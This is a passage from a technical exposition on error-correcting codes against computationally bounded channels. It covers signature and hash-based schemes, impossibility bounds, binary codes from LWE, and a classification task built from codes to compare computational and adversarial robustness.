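With signatures, the proof requires only that the code have an efficient list decoder, so any improvement in list decoding immediately gives a better scheme. The analysis of scrambling depends on how a particular family of codes behaves under random errors, so each new family needs its own analysis.

The proof also adapts to a sender and receiver who share a secret key. They can replace the signature with a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the key can create or check. These tags are usually shorter than signatures and faster to compute. Without the key, the forger cannot check which candidates are valid, so it picks a random candidate from a random transmission. In the example with 1,000 messages and 20 candidates each, its chance of success is at least 1/20,000 of the channel's, so if the channel's chance is non-negligible, the forger's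 is too. However, sharing a key loses an advantage of signatures, which require only the sender to keep a secret.

### How many errors the scheme corrects

The scheme corrects as many errors as its list decoder can handle, at almost the same rate. For binary codes, it can correct any error fraction up to 1/2 − γ at a positive rate, for any constant γ > 0, compared with the classical limit of 1/4. No scheme could tolerate an error fraction of 1/2, because a channel that replaces every bit with a random one changes about half of them and leaves no information about the message.

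At high error fractions, binary codes of this type have very low rates. Micali and colleagues cite list-decodable codes with rates proportional to γ⁸, γ⁶ log(1/γ) and γ⁴, while the capacity for random noise shrinks only as γ². At γ = 0.1, or 40% errors, γ⁴ is 0.0001 and the capacity is about 0.03. This comparison is rough because it ignores constant factors, but the gap widens as γ falls. Scrambling with a shared secret reaches the capacity, so it still gives a much better binary rate than this scheme does with those codes.

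The scheme does better over large alphabets, where with Reed–Solomon codes it corrects an error fraction of up to 1 − √R. At rate R = 0.09, this limit is 0.70, while classical unique decoding reaches (1 − 0.09)/2 = 0.455. In a codeword of 1,000 symbols, the receiver can therefore recover the 90 message symbols after the channel changes up to 700 symbols, instead of 455. Whenever R is below 1/4, the limit is higher than 1/2. No code of any rate can achieve this against an unbounded channel, because two codewords of length n differ in at most n positions.

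The limit of 1 − √R comes from the known decoding algorithm for Reed–Solomon codes, not from the signatures. In *Explicit Capacity-Achieving List-Decodable Codes*, Guruswami and Rudra (2005) constructed codes of rate R with efficient list decoding up to an error fraction of 1 − R − ε, for any ε > 0. These are "folded" Reed–Solomon codes, which bundle several neighbouring symbols of a Reed–Solomon codeword into one larger symbol. Peikert combined them with the signature scheme and raised its limit to 1 − R. The journal version, *Optimal error correction for computationally bounded noise* (Micali, Peikert and colleagues, 2010), states the same limit. At R = 0.09, this limit is 0.91, twice the classical 0.455.

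No scheme can correct an error fraction above 1 − R, because at least Rn symbols must arrive intact to convey Rn symbols of message. Ordinary Reed–Solomon codes may also be able to handle more errors than the known algorithm corrects. *Unique Decoding of Reed–Solomon and Related Codes for Semi-Adversarial Errors* (2025) reports that most of them have short lists at error fractions close to 1 − R, but that finding those lists efficiently seems out of reach for now.

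The table compares the largest error fraction that each method corrects over a large alphabet. The folded codes approach but do not reach the values in the last column.

| Rate R | Classical unique decoding | Scrambled Reed–Solomon | Signed Reed–Solomon | Signed folded Reed–Solomon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.455 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | no gain | 0.29 | 0.50 |

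List decoding and repeated signature checks can be slow, but Peikert shows that the receiver can often skip them by first running an ordinary unique decoder. With a Reed–Solomon code of rate 0.09, the receiver can accept the decoded codeword at once if it differs from the received string in less than 21% of positions. The transmitted codeword differs from the received string in at most 70% of positions, so the two codewords differ from each other in less than 91%. Different codewords of this code differ in more than 91% of positions, so the two must be the same. The receiver needs the slower procedure only when the noise is heavier, and it can then check candidates in descending order of counter value and stop at the first valid signature. With a folded code used close to the 1 − R limit, the shortcut works only when there are very few errors.

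### Why the counter, the secret and the time limit are all necessary

The scheme relies on a sender that keeps a counter, a signing key that the channel does not know, and a channel with limited computing time. Micali and colleagues prove that removing any one of these restores the limit of 1/4 for binary codes. Their result covers every scheme of the same general kind, including those without signatures. For an alphabet of q symbols, Peikert gives the limit as (q − 1)/(2q), which is 0.375 for four symbols and approaches 1/2 for large alphabets. Each proof describes an attack that uses a string midway between two codewords.

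Suppose first that neither the sender nor the receiver keeps any state. The channel chooses a random message m for the sender to encode and delivers the codeword intact. It then chooses another random message, m′, for the sender to encode. If the two codewords differ in fewer than n/2 positions, the channel replaces the second with a midpoint between them, which takes about n/4 changes. The same string could have resulted from sending m′ first and m second. A receiver with no memory cannot tell these cases apart, so it errs about half the time.

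The attack works only if the two codewords are close enough. By the sharper version of the Plotkin bound, any 2n + 1 binary codewords include such a pair, so a random pair is this close with probability at least about 1/(2n²). For n = 1,000, this lower bound is about one in two million. That is still more than negligible, and the probability is close to one half for codewords that look random.

Secret keys do not prevent this attack, even if the sender and receiver share them, because the sender supplies both codewords. The attack needs an earlier codeword made with the same key, so it does not work against scrambling, which uses each part of its key only once. Classifiers usually work with independently drawn examples, which have no counter to order them.

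If the sender keeps a counter but has no secret, the channel can run the encoder itself with the same counter value, so the counter does not help. Given the sender's codeword for a random message, the channel encodes 2n other random messages. At least one pair among these 2n + 1 codewords differs in fewer than n/2 positions. The transmitted codeword is as likely as any other to be in such a pair, so the probability that it is in one is at least 2/(2n + 1). In that case, the channel delivers the midpoint of the pair and the receiver errs about half the time. For n = 1,000, the overall failure probability is at least about one in 2,000.

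This attack still works when only the receiver has a secret, because the channel only has to imitate the sender. In *Achieving Shannon Capacity for Computationally Bounded Errors*, Lu, Silbak and Wichs (2026) studied binary codes in which the receiver has a secret key and the sender uses only the matching public key. Under cryptographic assumptions, their codes reach rates near 1 − H(p) with unique decoding for p below 1/4. For p between 1/4 and 1/2, the decoder returns a list, as the impossibility result requires. The receiver's secret can therefore help raise the rate, but unique decoding beyond 1/4 requires the sender to have a secret.

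A channel with unlimited computing time could forge signatures. A more general attack works against every scheme in which the receiver keeps no state and has no secrets. The channel requests up to 2n + 1 different messages, one at a time. For each codeword, it works out how the receiver would decode every string within about n/4 changes. If the receiver would decode one of these strings incorrectly at least half the time, the channel delivers that string and stops. Otherwise, it delivers the codeword intact and requests the next message.

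The search must eventually succeed. Two of the codewords differ in fewer than n/2 positions, so some string r lies within about n/4 changes of both. If the channel found nothing to exploit near the earlier codeword, the receiver must decode r to the earlier message more than half the time. The channel can therefore deliver r when the sender transmits the later message, for which that answer is wrong. For n = 1,000, the search covers roughly 2⁸⁰⁰ strings per codeword, far beyond any polynomial-time channel.

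If the sender and receiver share a secret, the channel can't carry out this search, because it can no longer work out what the receiver would output. Langberg's private codes withstand computationally unbounded channels in this way. Peikert interprets them as a version of the same scheme that replaces the signature with an authentication code secure against unlimited computing power.

All three impossibility results apply only above their thresholds. At rate 1/2 over a large alphabet, the improvement from 0.25 to 0.50 is entirely at error fractions below 1/2, so they do not rule out achieving it without a counter or a secret.

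## Codes that need no secret

With signatures, the sender has to keep a key secret and maintain a counter. Since 2020, several papers have replaced the signature with a hash of the message, which anyone can compute. The channel then has all the information that the sender and receiver have before a message is sent, and only its limited computing time keeps it from causing a wrong decoding. At the same error fraction, these codes can carry more data than is possible against an unbounded channel. But unlike the signature scheme, they cannot correct error fractions above 1/4 with a binary alphabet, or above 1/2 with any alphabet.

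### Why the code needs randomness

As with Guruswami and Smith's codes, the encoder has to use some randomness, because a channel can have a deterministic code's worst error pattern built in. For a code of length 1,000, the error pattern and the message to attack together take less than 2,000 bits. Cryptographers call attackers non-uniform if they may contain a polynomial amount of such information, however long it took to compute. Silbak and Wichs design their codes to withstand such attackers.

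A fixed hash function has the same weakness. Some pair of inputs must share a digest, so a short program that prints such a pair exists, even if nobody knows how to write it. Theorists therefore define collision resistance for a large family of functions, from which a random seed selects one. A 256-bit seed selects among 2²⁵⁶ functions, too many for the attacker to store a collision for each. Codes for bounded channels use the same remedy. A random string selects the code, and the channel must be designed before that string is drawn.

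### Randomised, seeded and self-seeded codes

A randomised code draws a fresh random string for every message. The attacker chooses the message first, then sees the codeword and picks the errors. The decoder does not know the random string in advance.

A seeded code uses one random string, the seed, which the sender, the receiver and the attacker all know. The seed doesn't need to be secret, but the sender and receiver must agree on it and trust that it is random.

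In a self-seeded code, the encoder chooses a random seed by itself and can reuse it for any number of messages. The attacker knows the seed, but the decoder needs only the codeword it receives. Silbak and Wichs give the example of software makers who each choose their own seed and whose programs can still decode one another's files.

Security also depends on when the attacker picks the message. Under selective security, the attacker must choose a message before seeing the seed. Under adaptive security, the attacker sees the seed first and can look for a message that it protects badly. Selective security is enough for a publisher who finishes a book and then draws a seed to encode it. A storage service that uses one seed for years needs adaptive security, because customers who know the seed can design files around it.

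Randomised codes need only the selective kind, because the random string does not yet exist when the attacker picks the message. Self-seeded codes need the adaptive kind. Any self-seeded code can also serve as a randomised or a seeded code.

### Detecting errors with a hash

The simplest code that Silbak and Wichs describe only detects errors. For example, the encoder can split a message of 1,024,000 bits into 20 blocks of 51,200 bits. It picks a 256-bit seed, computes a 256-bit hash of the whole message, and attaches both to every block. Each enlarged block counts as one symbol. The decoder checks that all 20 copies of the seed agree, that all 20 copies of the hash agree, and that the hash is correct for the message it received.

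If the channel leaves at least one symbol unchanged, that symbol still contains the original r and y. The decoder will accept a different message only if that message also hashes to y under r, so the channel would have to find a collision. The code, whose rate is 0.99, therefore detects changes to any 19 of its 20 symbols. By the Singleton bound, an ordinary code of this length and rate cannot guarantee that it will detect a change to even one symbol.

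The drawback is that each symbol must be much longer than the seed and hash together. The seed and hash must also grow with the message for the security proof to work.

### Correcting errors with a hash

Attaching r and y to every block amounts to a repetition code. Silbak and Wichs replace it with a "control code", which spreads the pair (r, y) over n small symbols. The pair is very short compared with the message, so the control code can have a tiny rate, and any two of its codewords can differ in, say, 99% of positions. To correct errors as well as detect them, the encoder also protects the message with a list-decodable code. The complete scheme works as follows:

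1. The encoder takes its seed r and computes the hash y of the message m.
2. It encodes m with the list-decodable code, which gives n data symbols.
3. It encodes the pair (r, y) with the control code, which gives n control symbols.
4. It joins the first data symbol to the first control symbol, the second to the second, and so on, and transmits the n combined symbols.
5. The decoder separates the two parts. It list-decodes the data part to get candidate messages, and uniquely decodes the control part to get r and y.
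6. It outputs the candidate whose hash under r equals y.

```
data part       d1   d2   d3   ...   dn     encodes m
control part    c1   c2   c3   ...   cn     encodes r and y
                --   --   --         --
transmitted     s1   s2   s3   ...   sn     each s holds one d and one c
```

Joining the symbols in this way, which Silbak and Wichs call folding, prevents the channel from concentrating all its errors on the shorter codeword, as it could when signatures were encoded separately. Both codewords now span all n positions, so a channel that changes 40% of the transmitted symbols damages at most 40% of either one. The control part can still be small in bits. If each data symbol has 100 times as many bits as its control symbol, the control part lowers the rate by about 1%.

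Suppose n = 1,000 and the channel may change 400 symbols. The list decoder handles 400 errors at a rate just below 0.6, so the true message is on the list. Any two control codewords differ in about 990 positions, so unique decoding of the control part also handles 400 errors and recovers the sender's r and y. The decoder can therefore fail only if the list contains another message whose hash under r is also y.

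Any channel that causes such an error yields a collision finder. The finder receives a random seed r, gives it to the channel, and lets the channel choose a message and corrupt its codeword. It then list-decodes the result and searches the list for a second message with the same hash. Each step takes polynomial time, so if collisions are infeasible to find, no polynomial-time channel can cause wrong decodings with more than negligible probability.

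For a randomised code, the hash family needs only a weaker property than collision resistance. The attacker names one message before seeing the seed, then has to find a second message that collides with it. Families that resist this attack are called universal one-way hash functions, and cryptographers can build them from any one-way function. Nobody has shown how to build collision-resistant functions from one-way functions alone, but most of the concrete assumptions in cryptography, such as the hardness of factoring, are enough to build them.

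For any error fraction ρ below 1/2, the scheme corrects errors at a rate as close to 1 − ρ as desired. At rate 0.6, it can correct errors in nearly 40% of the symbols, compared with 20% against an unbounded channel. A version for detecting errors works at a rate close to 1 even when the error fraction is also close to 1. At rate 0.9, it can detect changes to 90% of the symbols, compared with 10% for an ordinary code. The encoder and decoder run in a fixed polynomial time, so the channel may have more computing time than they do.

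The alphabet no longer grows with the message length, but it is still enormous. To come within ε of the ideal rate, the proof uses data symbols of at least (4/ε)⁵ bits. For ε = 0.1, that is about 100 million bits, or 13 megabytes per symbol. With symbols this large, flipping one bit in every symbol counts as an error fraction of 100%, so the guarantee offers little protection against scattered errors. A more careful choice of codes could probably reduce the symbol size.

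### Why the hash functions are necessary

Silbak and Wichs also prove that nobody can build such codes from weaker assumptions. For example, a self-seeded code might encode 900 symbols' worth of message in 1,000 symbols, a rate of 0.9, and detect changes to 500 of them. Keeping only the first 500 symbols of each codeword compresses 900 symbols' worth of message into 500, so some messages must give the same output.

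Anyone who found two such messages would have two codewords that differ in at most 500 positions. An attacker could have the sender encode one message, then replace its codeword with the other, and the decoder would not detect the change. Since the code does detect such changes, finding two such messages must be infeasible, so the shortened encoder is a collision-resistant hash function. The argument for error correction is similar, but the attacker delivers a midpoint between the two codewords.

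The proof also works if the decoder knows the seed, so it covers adaptively secure seeded codes. Over large alphabets, agreeing on a seed in advance therefore does not allow a weaker assumption than letting the encoder choose the seed alone.

Randomised codes require one-way functions to exist. If they did not, a channel could read the first 500 symbols of a codeword and efficiently sample a message and random string that would have produced them. Those symbols do not contain enough information to determine the message, so the sampled message would differ from the real one at least half the time. The channel could then deliver the codeword for the sampled message and random string, changing at most 500 symbols.

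### Binary codes and pseudodistance

Folding does not work for binary codes, because a single bit cannot hold both data and control information. Placing the control bits in separate positions would let the channel concentrate its errors on them.

Grossman, Holmgren and Yogev, who introduced seeded codes in *Transparent error correcting in a computationally bounded world* (2020), put the hash inside the message instead. Their encoder appends the hash h(m) to m, applies a public random permutation, and encodes the result with a list-decodable code. The permutation shuffles the set of all possible strings, not the positions within one string as Lipton's scrambling did. The decoder list-decodes, undoes the permutation, discards every candidate with the wrong hash, and picks the remaining one whose codeword is nearest to the received string.

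The analysis relies on what Grossman and colleagues call pseudodistance. A code has pseudodistance d if no polynomial-time attacker can find two messages whose codewords differ in fewer than d positions, though such pairs may well exist. Suppose the channel changes e symbols, and d is greater than 2e. If two candidates had codewords within distance e of the received string, those codewords would be within 2e of each other. The channel and the list decoder together would then have found a pair closer than d in polynomial time, which contradicts the pseudodistance.

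The scheme needs its list decoder because pseudodistance alone does not make errors correctable. If a public program scrambled every n-bit string into another n-bit string so thoroughly that nobody could predict its output without running it, finding two inputs with outputs much less than n/2 apart would be infeasible. The pseudodistance would then be about n/2, but every string would be a codeword, so the decoder could not detect even one flipped bit.

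The proof for the binary code needs a hash function for which nobody can find two messages whose hashes put their codewords close together. Collision resistance is not enough, because each candidate comes with its own hash, which only has to be correct for that candidate. With folding, by contrast, a false candidate has to match the sender's hash, which the decoder recovers separately.

This property is a case of correlation intractability. A hash function is correlation-intractable for a relation if nobody can feasibly find inputs that, together with their hashes, satisfy it. The relation must be one that random hash values would almost never satisfy. Collision resistance is another two-input case, in which the relation is that the two hashes are equal.

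Grossman and colleagues' security proof holds only in the random oracle model, which treats the hash as a random function that everyone can query but nobody can analyse. In that model, an attacker who computes 2⁶⁰ hashes of 256 bits each succeeds with probability roughly 2⁻¹³⁶. In 2025, Silbak and Wichs still knew of no real hash function that provably has the general property under a standard assumption.

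### Binary codes from standard assumptions

Silbak and Wichs (2025), in *Binary Codes for Error Detection and Correction in a Computationally Bounded World*, found a code that needs a weaker kind of hash. Its security follows from the learning with errors assumption (LWE), which states that it is infeasible to solve large systems of linear equations when each equation contains a small random error. The codeword for a message m is

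c = mB + h(m)G,

where B and G are matrices of bits and all arithmetic is modulo 2. The rows of B and G together generate a code that can be list-decoded up to the error fraction p. The rows of G alone generate a code of very low rate that can be list-decoded up to 2p.

Suppose the decoder's list contains the true message m and a false message m′, both with correct hashes. Their codewords are each within pn positions of the received string, so they are within 2pn of each other. If e marks the positions where they differ, then

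h(m′)G = (m − m′)B + h(m)G + e.

Without e, the right-hand side is a string anyone can compute from m, m′ and h(m). Decoding this string with the code of G gives a short list that must contain h(m′). If the hash has 256 bits and the list has 1,000 entries, a random hash value is on the list with probability about 2⁻²⁴⁶. The code is therefore secure if nobody can find an m′ whose hash is on the list.

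Earlier work had built hash functions from LWE that make it infeasible to find an input whose hash is on a short list, but only if the rule for computing the list is fixed before the hash function is chosen. Here the rule uses h(m), so it depends on the hash function. Silbak and Wichs solve this by building h from pairs of such functions. They compute a short collision-resistant digest z of the message, then use each bit of z to select one function from the corresponding pair. The outputs of the selected functions together form h(m).

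The digests of m and m′ must differ in some bit j, since otherwise the attacker has found a collision. For that bit, h(m′) uses the function that h(m) did not use. The rule for the list therefore does not depend on this function, so the earlier guarantee applies. The proof still requires fixing the rule, including m, before drawing the function, so the code has only selective security.

The code corrects any error fraction below 1/4. It can also detect error fractions close to 1/2 at a rate close to 1, where an ordinary binary code has a rate close to zero. No binary code of positive rate can detect error fractions above 1/2, because two random codewords differ in at most half their positions reasonably often, and a channel can then replace one with the other.

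For adaptive security, Silbak and Wichs offered a second code that relies on a less established assumption. The encoder rewrites the message in base 3 and multiplies it by a random matrix modulo 3. It then rewrites the result in base 2 and multiplies it by a random matrix modulo 2. An attacker could defeat either multiplication alone with linear algebra, but mixing the two moduli appears to make close codewords hard to find. This code detects error fractions close to 1/2 at rates close to 1. Combined with a list-decodable code, it also corrects errors, but only up to an error fraction somewhere between 0.05 and 0.1. The binary version of the 2020 code reaches its full rate in a similar range.

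In *Binary Codes for Computationally Bounded Errors Under Standard Crypto Assumptions*, Lu, Silbak and Wichs (2025) then achieved adaptive security for all error fractions below 1/4. They built a stronger correlation-intractable hash from LWE or from any of three older assumptions, which concern discrete logarithms or arithmetic modulo numbers that are hard to factor. Their codes match the rate of the best known binary codes with efficient list decoding.

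### How much data the binary codes carry

That rate, called the Blokh–Zyablov bound, is well below the capacity for random noise. For error fractions just under 1/4, Silbak and Wichs give a capacity of 0.188, an achieved rate of 0.037, and a rate of zero against an unbounded channel. (Integrating their formula for the bound gives about 0.042, not 0.037.) A 10,000-bit codeword would carry about 1,880 message bits at capacity and 370 at the achieved rate.

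The table includes two lower error fractions, calculated from the same formulas. The last column is the Gilbert–Varshamov bound.

| Error fraction | Capacity for random noise | Seeded codes | Unbounded channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| just under 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.037 | 0 |

At an error fraction of 0.1, the seeded codes have a slightly lower rate than the Gilbert–Varshamov bound guarantees against an unbounded channel, but at 0.2 their rate is higher. The bound guarantees only that suitable codes exist, while the seeded codes also have efficient decoders.

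The remaining gap to capacity is due to list decoding. *Efficient and rate-optimal list-decoding in the presence of minimal feedback* (2025) reports that no binary codes are known with efficient list decoding above the Blokh–Zyablov bound. Codes that beat this bound would directly raise the rate of the LWE code if they also contained a low-rate part like the code of G.

Lu and colleagues (2026) instead start with codes that reach capacity using a shared secret key, and that remain secure when the attacker can request encodings and decodings of its choice. They then publish obfuscated versions of the encoder and decoder, which anyone can run but which should reveal nothing about the key inside. These programs serve as the seed. The rate rises to 1 − H(p) for every p below 1/4, and is close to 0.188 when p is near 1/4.

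The security proof assumes ideal obfuscation, so Lu and colleagues call the result heuristic. The construction also requires a secret, at least briefly. An ordinary seed is only a random string, but whoever prepares these programs knows the key and could keep a copy.

### The ceilings that remain

None of these codes corrects an error fraction above 1/4 over a binary alphabet or 1/2 over a large one, because the channel can still encode a different message and deliver a word halfway between the two codewords.

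Without a secret, limiting the channel's computing time therefore improves the rate at a given error fraction but does not raise these ceilings. Over a large alphabet, the benefit shrinks as the rate falls. At rate 0.6, the correctable error fraction doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. At rate 0.09, it rises only from 0.455 to just under 0.5, while the signature scheme reaches 0.91.

The table compares the main schemes. Except where it mentions a list, the decoder returns a single message.

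| Scheme | What it needs | Channel's computing time | Correctable error fraction | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Shared secret, never reused | Any polynomial | Binary: below 1/2 | One-way functions |
| Micali and colleagues | Sender's signing key and counter | Any polynomial | Binary: below 1/2; large alphabet: up to 1 − R | One-way functions |
| Guruswami and Smith | Fresh randomness and a public random string | Less than the decoder's | Binary: below 1/2, with a list | None |
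| Shaltiel and Silbak, 2022 | Fresh randomness and a public random string | Less than the decoder's | Binary: below 1/4 | None |
| Grossman and colleagues | Shared seed | Any polynomial | Large alphabet: below 1/2; binary: small fractions at full rate | Random oracle |
| Silbak and Wichs, randomised | Fresh randomness | Any polynomial | Large alphabet: below 1/2 | One-way functions |
| Silbak and Wichs, self-seeded | Seed chosen by the encoder | Any polynomial | Large alphabet: below 1/2 | Collision-resistant hashing |
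| Silbak and Wichs, binary | Shared seed, drawn after the message | Any polynomial | Binary: below 1/4 | LWE |
| Lu and colleagues, 2025 | Shared seed | Any polynomial | Binary: below 1/4 | LWE or one of three others |
| Lu and colleagues, 2026 | Obfuscated programs as the seed | Any polynomial | Binary: below 1/4 | Ideal obfuscation |

A higher rate is of little use to a classifier if the message is only a label, because a label contains so few bits that ordinary codes already reach the ceiling. For example, repeating the classical simplex code ten times gives 1,024 labels binary codewords of length 10,230, any two of which differ in 5,120 positions. Nearest-codeword decoding then corrects 2,559 errors, or 25%, even against an unbounded channel.

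The rate matters when the codeword has to carry much more than a label, such as the full content of a picture. Someone still has to encode the picture before the attack, but any camera or program could do so without a key. An attacker could encode a picture too, so a valid hash doesn't show who produced it.

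## A classification task built directly from a code

The simplest way to apply a code's guarantee to classification is to make the inputs codewords. The label is then a function of the encoded message, and the classifier finds it by decoding. Silbak and Wichs do not discuss classification, and there seems to be no published version of the task below. Its guarantee is not an established result, but it follows from their theorem on randomised codes by a short argument that readers can check.

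### The task

The inputs come from a randomised code of rate R. Whoever sets up the task draws a random string a, which has k bits like the messages, and one more random bit b, and publishes both. Each labelled example then arises as follows:

1. The sampler draws a random message m of k bits.
2. It draws a random string r and encodes m with it. The resulting codeword of n symbols is the input x.
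3. It counts the 1s in m at the positions where a also has a 1, and adds b. The label y is 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd.

For example, if m = 1011 and a = 1101, both strings have a 1 in the first and last positions. With b = 1 the total is 3, so the label is 1.

The bit b is included because the all-zeros message would otherwise have label 0 for every choice of a. When a and b are random, the labels of any two different messages are independent, and each label is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

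The classifier decodes its input and computes the label from the message. If decoding fails, it outputs 0, so it never rejects an input. It is always correct on unaltered inputs, because the decoder always recovers the message from an intact codeword. Nobody in this task holds a secret. The attacker may know the code, a, b and the classifier's program, and can read r from the codeword.

### Why efficient attackers fail

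Suppose some polynomial-time attacker made the classifier err with more than negligible probability. One could turn this attacker into a channel that defeats the code:

1. The channel names a random message and works out its label.
2. When it receives the codeword, it passes the codeword and the label to the attacker.
3. If the attacker wants to query the classifier, the channel runs the classifier itself. If the attacker wants more examples, the channel encodes more random messages.
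4. The channel delivers whatever string the attacker returns.

The attacker sees what it would see in the classification task. If the classifier gives the wrong label, the decoder has failed to return the right message, so the channel succeeds at least as often as the attacker. If one-way functions exist, Silbak and Wichs's theorem rules out such a channel for every ρ below 1/2, at a rate as close to 1 − ρ as desired. The classifier's computational risk is therefore negligible at these error fractions.

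The theorem requires the channel to choose the message before the encoder draws r. The task meets this condition because the sampler picks m at random, independently of r. If attackers could choose the message after seeing r, the task would need a self-seeded code, which requires collision-resistant hashing.

A learner who knows the code can recover a and b from labelled examples. Decoding each example gives one linear equation, modulo 2, in the k + 1 unknown bits, and slightly more than k + 1 examples are usually enough to solve for all of them. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) defines a learning task as a random draw of an input distribution together with a labelling rule, and counts it as learnable if a circuit of limited size can turn examples into an accurate model with high probability. The codeword task is learnable in this sense, with a circuit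 of polynomial size.

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) contains the published task closest in form to this one. That task also encodes a message with an error-correcting code, but its label comes from a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits. The task is computationally hard for the learner instead of the attacker.

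### Why every classifier fails against an unlimited attacker

A code with rate 0.6, codewords of 1,000 symbols and an alphabet of q symbols has q⁶⁰⁰ messages. For a given r, the messages can be grouped by the first 590 symbols of their codewords. There are at most q⁵⁹⁰ groups, so the average group contains at least q¹⁰ messages. With an alphabet of 256 symbols, q¹⁰ is 2⁸⁰, and Silbak and Wichs use far larger alphabets.

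Some groups may be much smaller than average, but they contain very few of the messages. With 256 symbols, all groups of fewer than 2⁴⁰ messages together contain at most 2⁴⁰ × 256⁵⁹⁰ messages, a fraction 2⁻⁴⁰ of the total.

The large groups contain almost equal numbers of both labels. Since any two labels are independent, the number of 1s in a group of N messages has a standard deviation of √N/2. In a group of 2⁴⁰ messages, or about a trillion, one label typically outnumbers the other by about a million. An attacker with unlimited computing time can therefore pair all but about one in a million messages with one that has the opposite label.

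Let c and c′ be the codewords of such a pair. The attacker sends both to the same string z:

```
positions         1–590     591–795    796–1000
c   (label 0)     shared    from c     from c
z                 shared    from c′    from c       205 changes from c
c′  (label 1)     shared    from c′    from c′      205 changes from c′
```

The two codewords are equally likely to be the original input, and the classifier's answer to z is wrong for one of them. Every classifier therefore errs half the time on paired inputs, so the lower bound on its adversarial risk is just under 1/2, and random guessing would do as well. The attacker does not need to know the classifier, because the same pairing works against all classifiers, including those with unlimited computing time. The argument does require the classifier to answer, since one that may reject inputs could reject z.

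At a general rate R, the paired codewords share their first (R − ε)n symbols, and the attack changes at most about (1 − R + ε)n/2 symbols. At rate 0.6 with ε = 0.01, the unlimited attacker needs 205 changes, while the code withstands up to 390 changes by any efficient attacker. As ε shrinks, these figures approach 20% and 40% of the symbols. Limiting the attacker's computing time helps the classifier exactly as much as it helps the code, so it helps less at low rates.

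The task proves that a gap can exist, but its inputs are too large for practical use. With ε = 0.1, the efficient attacker's limit at rate 0.6 is 30%, and the proof uses symbols of about 13 megabytes, so a single input of 1,000 symbols would be about 13 gigabytes.

### What the efficient attacker cannot find

Building z is trivial once the attacker has c′, but finding c′ is difficult. Different control codewords agree in only about 1% of positions, while c and c′ share 590 of their 1,000 symbols, so both must contain the same r and the same hash. The attacker would therefore have to find a second message with the same hash, which is infeasible.

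The gap on this task also requires one-way functions. Silbak and Wichs prove the same for randomised codes, using a channel that moves the input halfway towards a sampled codeword that begins the same way. If one-way functions don't exist, this channel also works against classifiers, though less well than the pairing.

The sampled message has the opposite label only about half the time, and the classifier errs on about half of those cases, so the attack succeeds with probability about 1/4. So if some classifier on this task has negligible computational risk at budgets above about (1 − R)/2, one-way functions must exist. Garg and colleagues left open whether a gap between computational and adversarial risk yields one-way functions in general, but it does for the codeword task.

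Garg and colleagues also considered whether a task could exist where an attacker with unlimited computing time can defeat every classifier, but some classifier is robust against attackers with limited computing time. They noted that this looks impossible for natural tasks such as recognising images, because human judgement is a robust classifier. They instead showed that, on a certain task, every polynomial-time learning algorithm produces a vulnerable classifier, though a robust one may still exist.

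Every classifier fails on the codeword task because only codewords have true labels, and the right answer for an altered input z depends on which codeword the attacker started from. The attack therefore counts as successful only under the convention that the correct output is the original input's label.

### Binary inputs

A version with binary inputs can use a seeded code, whose public seed becomes part of the task. The sampler draws its messages independently of the seed, so selective security is enough, and the LWE-based code by Silbak and Wichs provides it. With the adaptively secure code by Lu and colleagues, the attacker could choose the message after seeing the seed. In both versions, the computational risk is negligible at every error fraction below 1/4.

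Showing that unlimited attackers do much better is harder. For error fractions just under 1/4, the rate is about 0.037. Among codewords that share their first 3.7% of bits, an average pair differs in at most half of the remaining bits, or about 48% of all positions. An attacker can move one codeword halfway to the other by changing about 24% of positions. By this argument, the gap runs only from about 0.24 to 0.25, compared with 0.20 to 0.40 for the large alphabet at rate 0.6. Sharper bounds on binary codes might widen it.

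### A midpoint attack that needs only examples

An efficient attacker can reach a midpoint without finding any hash collisions if it makes more changes. It only needs an example from the other class, which it can draw from the sampler in the attack game of Garg and colleagues. They point out that a large enough pool of examples can replace the sampler, so an attacker could use a labelled dataset instead.

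Suppose that there are two equally likely classes and that the attacker may change b symbols. The attack works on any such task, whether or not the inputs are codewords:

1. The attacker receives an input x with label y, and draws examples until it finds one, x′, with the other label. This takes two draws on average.
2. If x and x′ differ in more than 2b positions, the attacker returns x unchanged.
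3. Otherwise, it builds a midpoint. At half of the positions where the two differ, it uses the symbol from the example with label 0, and at the other half it uses the symbol from the example with label 1.

The rule for building the midpoint depends only on the two examples and their labels, and not on which of them was the original input. The classifier therefore receives the same string in both cases. Since both cases are equally likely, it errs half the time whenever the attacker delivers a midpoint. For every classifier that always answers,

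computational risk ≥ ½ × Pr[x and x′ differ in at most 2b positions],

where x and x′ are random examples of opposite classes. If 30% of such pairs are close enough, no classifier can have a computational risk below 15%.

The bound applies even if the classifier has unlimited computing time or a secret key. Signatures on the inputs would not lower it, because x′ would also carry a genuine signature, so the attacker would not need to forge one.

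This is essentially the attack with which Micali and colleagues defeat a stateless sender. A counter stops it there by letting the receiver tell which message is newer, but independently drawn examples have no order, so a classifier has no basis for choosing x over x′. To prevent the attack, the task would have to keep genuine examples of the other class away from the attacker or ensure they are too far from x to be useful.

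With more examples, the attacker can often find a closer match. Suppose it forms a set of N examples from each class, including x, and uses a fixed rule to pair as many examples as possible with examples of the opposite class within distance 2b. Because x is equally likely to be any of the 2N examples, the classifier's risk is at least half the average share of examples that are paired. This bound is at least as good for the attacker as the bound for a single draw.

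The unlimited attack on the codeword task applies the same procedure to every codeword at once. An efficient attacker sees only polynomially many codewords, and almost certainly no two of them share their first 590 symbols. Over a large alphabet, two random codewords differ almost everywhere, so the attacker can move one halfway to the other by changing almost half the symbols. The codeword task therefore can't be computationally robust at an error fraction of 1/2, whatever its rate.

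No other task with two equally likely classes can do better. Two inputs of length n differ in at most n positions, so an attacker who can change half the symbols can always reach a midpoint between the classes, and every classifier then errs at least half the time. If the attacker can change fewer symbols, the bound depends on how far apart the classes are, which must be measured for real data.

### How much a designer can achieve without cryptography

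A designer who may choose the inputs can put the classes as far apart as possible. If one class is coded as 1,001 zeros and the other as 1,001 ones, a majority vote gives the right label after any 500 changes, no matter how much computing time the attacker has. That error rate is just under the limit of 1/2 from the midpoint attack. The codeword task at rate 0.6 withstands only 40% errors, and only from efficient attackers.

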